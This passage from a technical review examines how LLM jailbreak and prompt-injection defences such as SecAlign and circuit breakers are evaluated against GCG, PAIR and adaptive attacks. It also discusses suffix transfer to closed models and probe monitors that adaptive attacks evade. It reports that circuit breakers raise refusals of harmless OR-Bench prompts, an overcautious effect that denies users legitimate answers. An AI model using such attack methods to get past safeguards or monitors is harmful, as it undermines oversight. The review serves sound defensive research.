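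The SecAlign tests ran new GCG searches on the defended weights. All 208 test prompts contained the same planted instruction, to print one particular word. GCG's success rate fell from 84% to 0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 89% to 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with almost no change in the usefulness of the models' ordinary answers. GCG's loss also stayed high. On the SecAlign version of Llama-3, it ended higher than it started on the StruQ version.

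This was a careful test by the standards of most defence papers. However, *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of SecAlign on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that used deeper access than a real attacker would have. The audit succeeded on 88% of prompts, while ordinary GCG succeeded on 6%, or 12% with as many steps as the audit used. Working suffixes therefore existed for most of the prompts, and GCG missed most of them.

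Even the ordinary GCG results differ between the two papers:

| Model with SecAlign | GCG, Chen and colleagues | GCG, Yang and colleagues | GCG with more steps, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 6% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1% | 18% | 22% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Not tested | 32% | 32% |

Yang and colleagues trained their own copies of the defended models and used 50 prompts, so small differences would mean little. The rise from 1% to 18% on Mistral is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Either the copies were less robust than the originals or the GCG runs were stronger, and the figures don't show which.

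### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers train on harmful answers instead of attacks. The reasoning is that every successful jailbreak has to make the model produce harmful text, whatever the prompt looks like, so a defence that disrupts the production of such text should work against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, minimised

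$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),\, h_\theta(x_s))\big) \;+\; c_r\, \big\lVert h_0(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r) \big\rVert_2 .$$

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>θ</sub> are the internal representations of the original model and the model in training, *x*<sub>s</sub> is harmful text, and *x*<sub>r</sub> is text that the model should still handle normally. The first term reaches zero when the new representation of harmful text is at right angles to the old one. The second term penalizes changes to the representations of ordinary conversations. The weight *c*<sub>s</sub> starts high and falls during training, while *c*<sub>r</sub> rises from zero. A model trained this way may begin a harmful answer and then produce nonsense. The training took 20 minutes on one A100.

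| | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Harmless WildChat requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, which appeared a few days after the code, reports that the defended model was moderately vulnerable to an attack that aimed for a different opening and highly vulnerable to one guided by the model's internal activations. The model also refused 38.5% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, up from 4%. This is compatible with the WildChat result, because WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, most of them unrelated to any forbidden subject, whereas OR-Bench's prompts are meant to look risky. Most users would rarely notice the defence, but it would often refuse legitimate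 questions about subjects such as poisons or burglary.

### Hard to break, or hard to search

For both R2D2 and SecAlign, a GCG loss that stays high can mean either that no suffix works or that the search missed the ones that do. The audit showed that working suffixes existed for most prompts against SecAlign, but nobody has established which explanation is true for R2D2.

Gradients can mislead a search in several ways. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences for image classifiers that had just appeared at one conference, and whose developers all claimed they withstood white-box attacks. Seven seemed strong because their gradients were of no use to the attacker. Some included a step with no meaningful gradient, some added randomness so that each gradient pointed somewhere different, and some chained so many computations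 together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that worked around these obstacles, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on this effect.

A fine-tuned language model has none of these devices. Its gradients are correct, but they describe the effect of tiny changes, whereas GCG has to swap whole tokens. If fine-tuning makes the loss flat or uneven around the starting suffix, the gradient ranks the swaps badly and GCG tests poor candidates. A tester could check for this by replacing the top-ranked swaps with random ones. If the loss fell just as fast, the gradient would not be helping the search.

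Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that an attack's search is failing. One is that the attack doesn't reach 100% success even with no limit on the size of its changes. Such an attack can turn any input into any other, so a failure must come from the search. The circuit-breaker results show this sign. The embedding attack in the table could use any vectors, whether or not they matched real tokens, but it succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama-3. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and reached 100%. By contrast, Xhonneux and colleagues' unlimited attack on continuous adversarial training drove the loss to zero every time, as it should. Schwinn's result shows that the original tests of circuit breakers included at least one attack that was working badly. It doesn't prove that GCG's 2.5% was wrong too, because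 GCG can only use real tokens.

Another sign of misleading gradients is a black-box attack that succeeds where a white-box attack fails, which *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls a strong indication. On images, both attacks usually work under the same limit on how far they may change the picture, so the white-box attack should do better because it has more information. The jailbreak attacks TAP and GCG work under different limits, so TAP's much higher success rate against R2D2 could mean only that rewording a request is a better attack than adding a suffix. A fair comparison would limit the black-box attack to suffixes of the same length as GCG's.

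BEAST, which builds suffixes without gradients, comes close to that. Yang and colleagues ran it directly on the SecAlign version of Llama-3, and it succeeded on none of 20 prompts. Anyone who had used this comparison to check for misleading gradients would have wrongly concluded that SecAlign's gradients were not misleading. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make the general point, for image classifiers, that a defence can show none of the warning signs and still look robust only because the attack's search failed. Researchers had begun to treat checking for those signs as a sufficient test.

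### Checks on a reported figure

Readers of a paper can't rerun its attacks, but they can check how the attacks were run, and most importantly whether the suffixes were newly generated or reused. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that defence papers mostly reuse fixed sets of old attack strings, or run a standard attack such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. They adapted their own attacks to each of 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, StruQ and a successor to SecAlign, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's saved prompt injections, but an adapted search got past both more than 95% of the time.

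Nasr and Carlini co-wrote the original GCG paper, but they and their colleagues now describe gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. GCG's failure to break a model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than its reputation as the standard white-box attack would suggest.

A GCG search can fail because its budget is too small. MAGIC's short search did worse than the plain request on one undefended model. A paper should therefore show that the same search, with the same settings, breaks the undefended model. SecAlign's tests pass this check, with attack success rates of 84% and 89%. But even a larger budget doesn't guarantee that GCG will find the attacks that work. Running it for longer on SecAlign raised the success rate by at most six points on any of the three models, and such a small gain could easily be mistaken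 for evidence that there was nothing left to find.

GCG also optimises the prompt to produce one particular opening, and a defence may suppress that opening without suppressing the harmful answer. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* says that all the prompt-optimising attacks in the circuit-breaker paper targeted this kind of opening, in which the model agrees to the request. The same doubt applies to R2D2, because its training explicitly makes the agreeing opening less likely. A low success rate is more convincing if the testers tried several openings, especially some that the defence's developers had not used.

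SecAlign's tests avoid most of the trouble with judges, because an attack succeeds only if the response begins with the required word. The strictness of this rule made little difference. When Chen and colleagues counted the word anywhere in the response, simple attacks on their defended Llama-7B still succeeded at most 1% of the time. Jailbreak tests have no such rule and need a judge. Circuit breakers make judging harder, because a response that starts harmfully and then turns into nonsense could be counted as a success or a failure for the attack. Zou and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier and checked its results by hand.

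A test on a small sample can miss a weakness. Zero successes on 40 requests, the number used in many tests of continuous adversarial training, is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%, while zero on Chen and colleagues' 208 prompts is compatible with about 1.4%. The number of separate searches also matters. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, ran GCG three times on a pair of Llama 2 chat models, looking for one suffix that would work on 25 requests. Two of the three suffixes produced no harmful answers from the models they were made for, so a team that had run only one search would probably have reported that the models were immune.

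An attacker needs only one method to work, so the share of requests that at least one attack breaks is more informative than an average. The circuit-breaker paper reports an average success rate of 3.8% on Llama-3 across nine attacks and the plain request with no attack. It doesn't give the combined share, which must be at least 9.6%, the success rate of the best single attack.

### Who can run a white-box attack

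Anyone can run GCG on a model whose weights are public, but a person who wants harmful answers from a model on their own computer has easier options, such as a short round of fine-tuning, which can remove its refusals. GCG is more useful when the attacker has the weights but somebody else runs the model, as when a company builds a chatbot on an open model or uses one to sort its customers' emails. An outsider can't retrain the company's copy, but can search for a suffix on a downloaded copy and then send it to the company's model. Prompt injection is a good example, although the attacker usually doesn't know the rest of the prompt and so needs a suffix that works with many different prompts.

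To attack a closed model, the attacker has to find a suffix on another model and hope that it transfers. The original GCG paper reported that this often worked, even against GPT-4. Meade and colleagues tested suffixes from the same combinations of source models on 13 open models. The suffixes worked on some models whose safety training consisted only of imitating good answers. On all six models trained on preferences between answers, which is closer to how companies train their own, the average gain from adding a suffix was close to zero. Suffixes made for either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 didn't work on the other.

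The set-up favoured the attacker, because searches could run for up to 24 hours and the test used the same 25 requests as the search. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5, so they don't think the original results were mistaken, only that they came from a narrow choice of models. They saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Poor transfer may partly reflect poor suffixes, though. Suffixes optimised for Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that model by an average of only four points, and a suffix that barely works on the model it was made for is unlikely to work on others. Meade and colleagues say that transferable suffixes may exist, and Yang and colleagues' results support this. An ordinary GCG suffix made for their SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B never worked on Meta's defended version of Llama-3.1-8B, but a suffix from their audit worked on 63.9% of prompts. Suffixes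 from their Mistral and Qwen models failed completely. Suffixes made on close relatives of the target seem to be the main risk, which should concern anyone who fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private.

Researchers disagree about how much all this should count. The argument for demanding white-box robustness comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system. An attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so a model that withstood the best possible white-box attack would withstand all the others. Yang and colleagues add that a developer who finds a weakness this way can fix it before release, but can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The argument from cryptography holds for the best possible attack, but GCG is often far weaker, so withstanding GCG doesn't show that a model would withstand other attacks.

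However, few real attackers can use gradients, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge of their own tests. Closed models also have other protections. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe small classifiers that read Gemini's internal activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind built them because training a model to refuse is not robust enough alone. A transferred suffix would have to get past such a monitor as well as the model's refusals. The monitor is a modest obstacle for a persistent attacker, since Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

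Such an attacker doesn't need gradients, either. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who beat the defences in every scenario, including those where the saved attacks had always failed. For a closed model, a 20% success rate under PAIR is therefore more worrying than 20% under GCG, because any customer could run PAIR. For an open model that other companies build into their products, the two figures deserve about equal weight.
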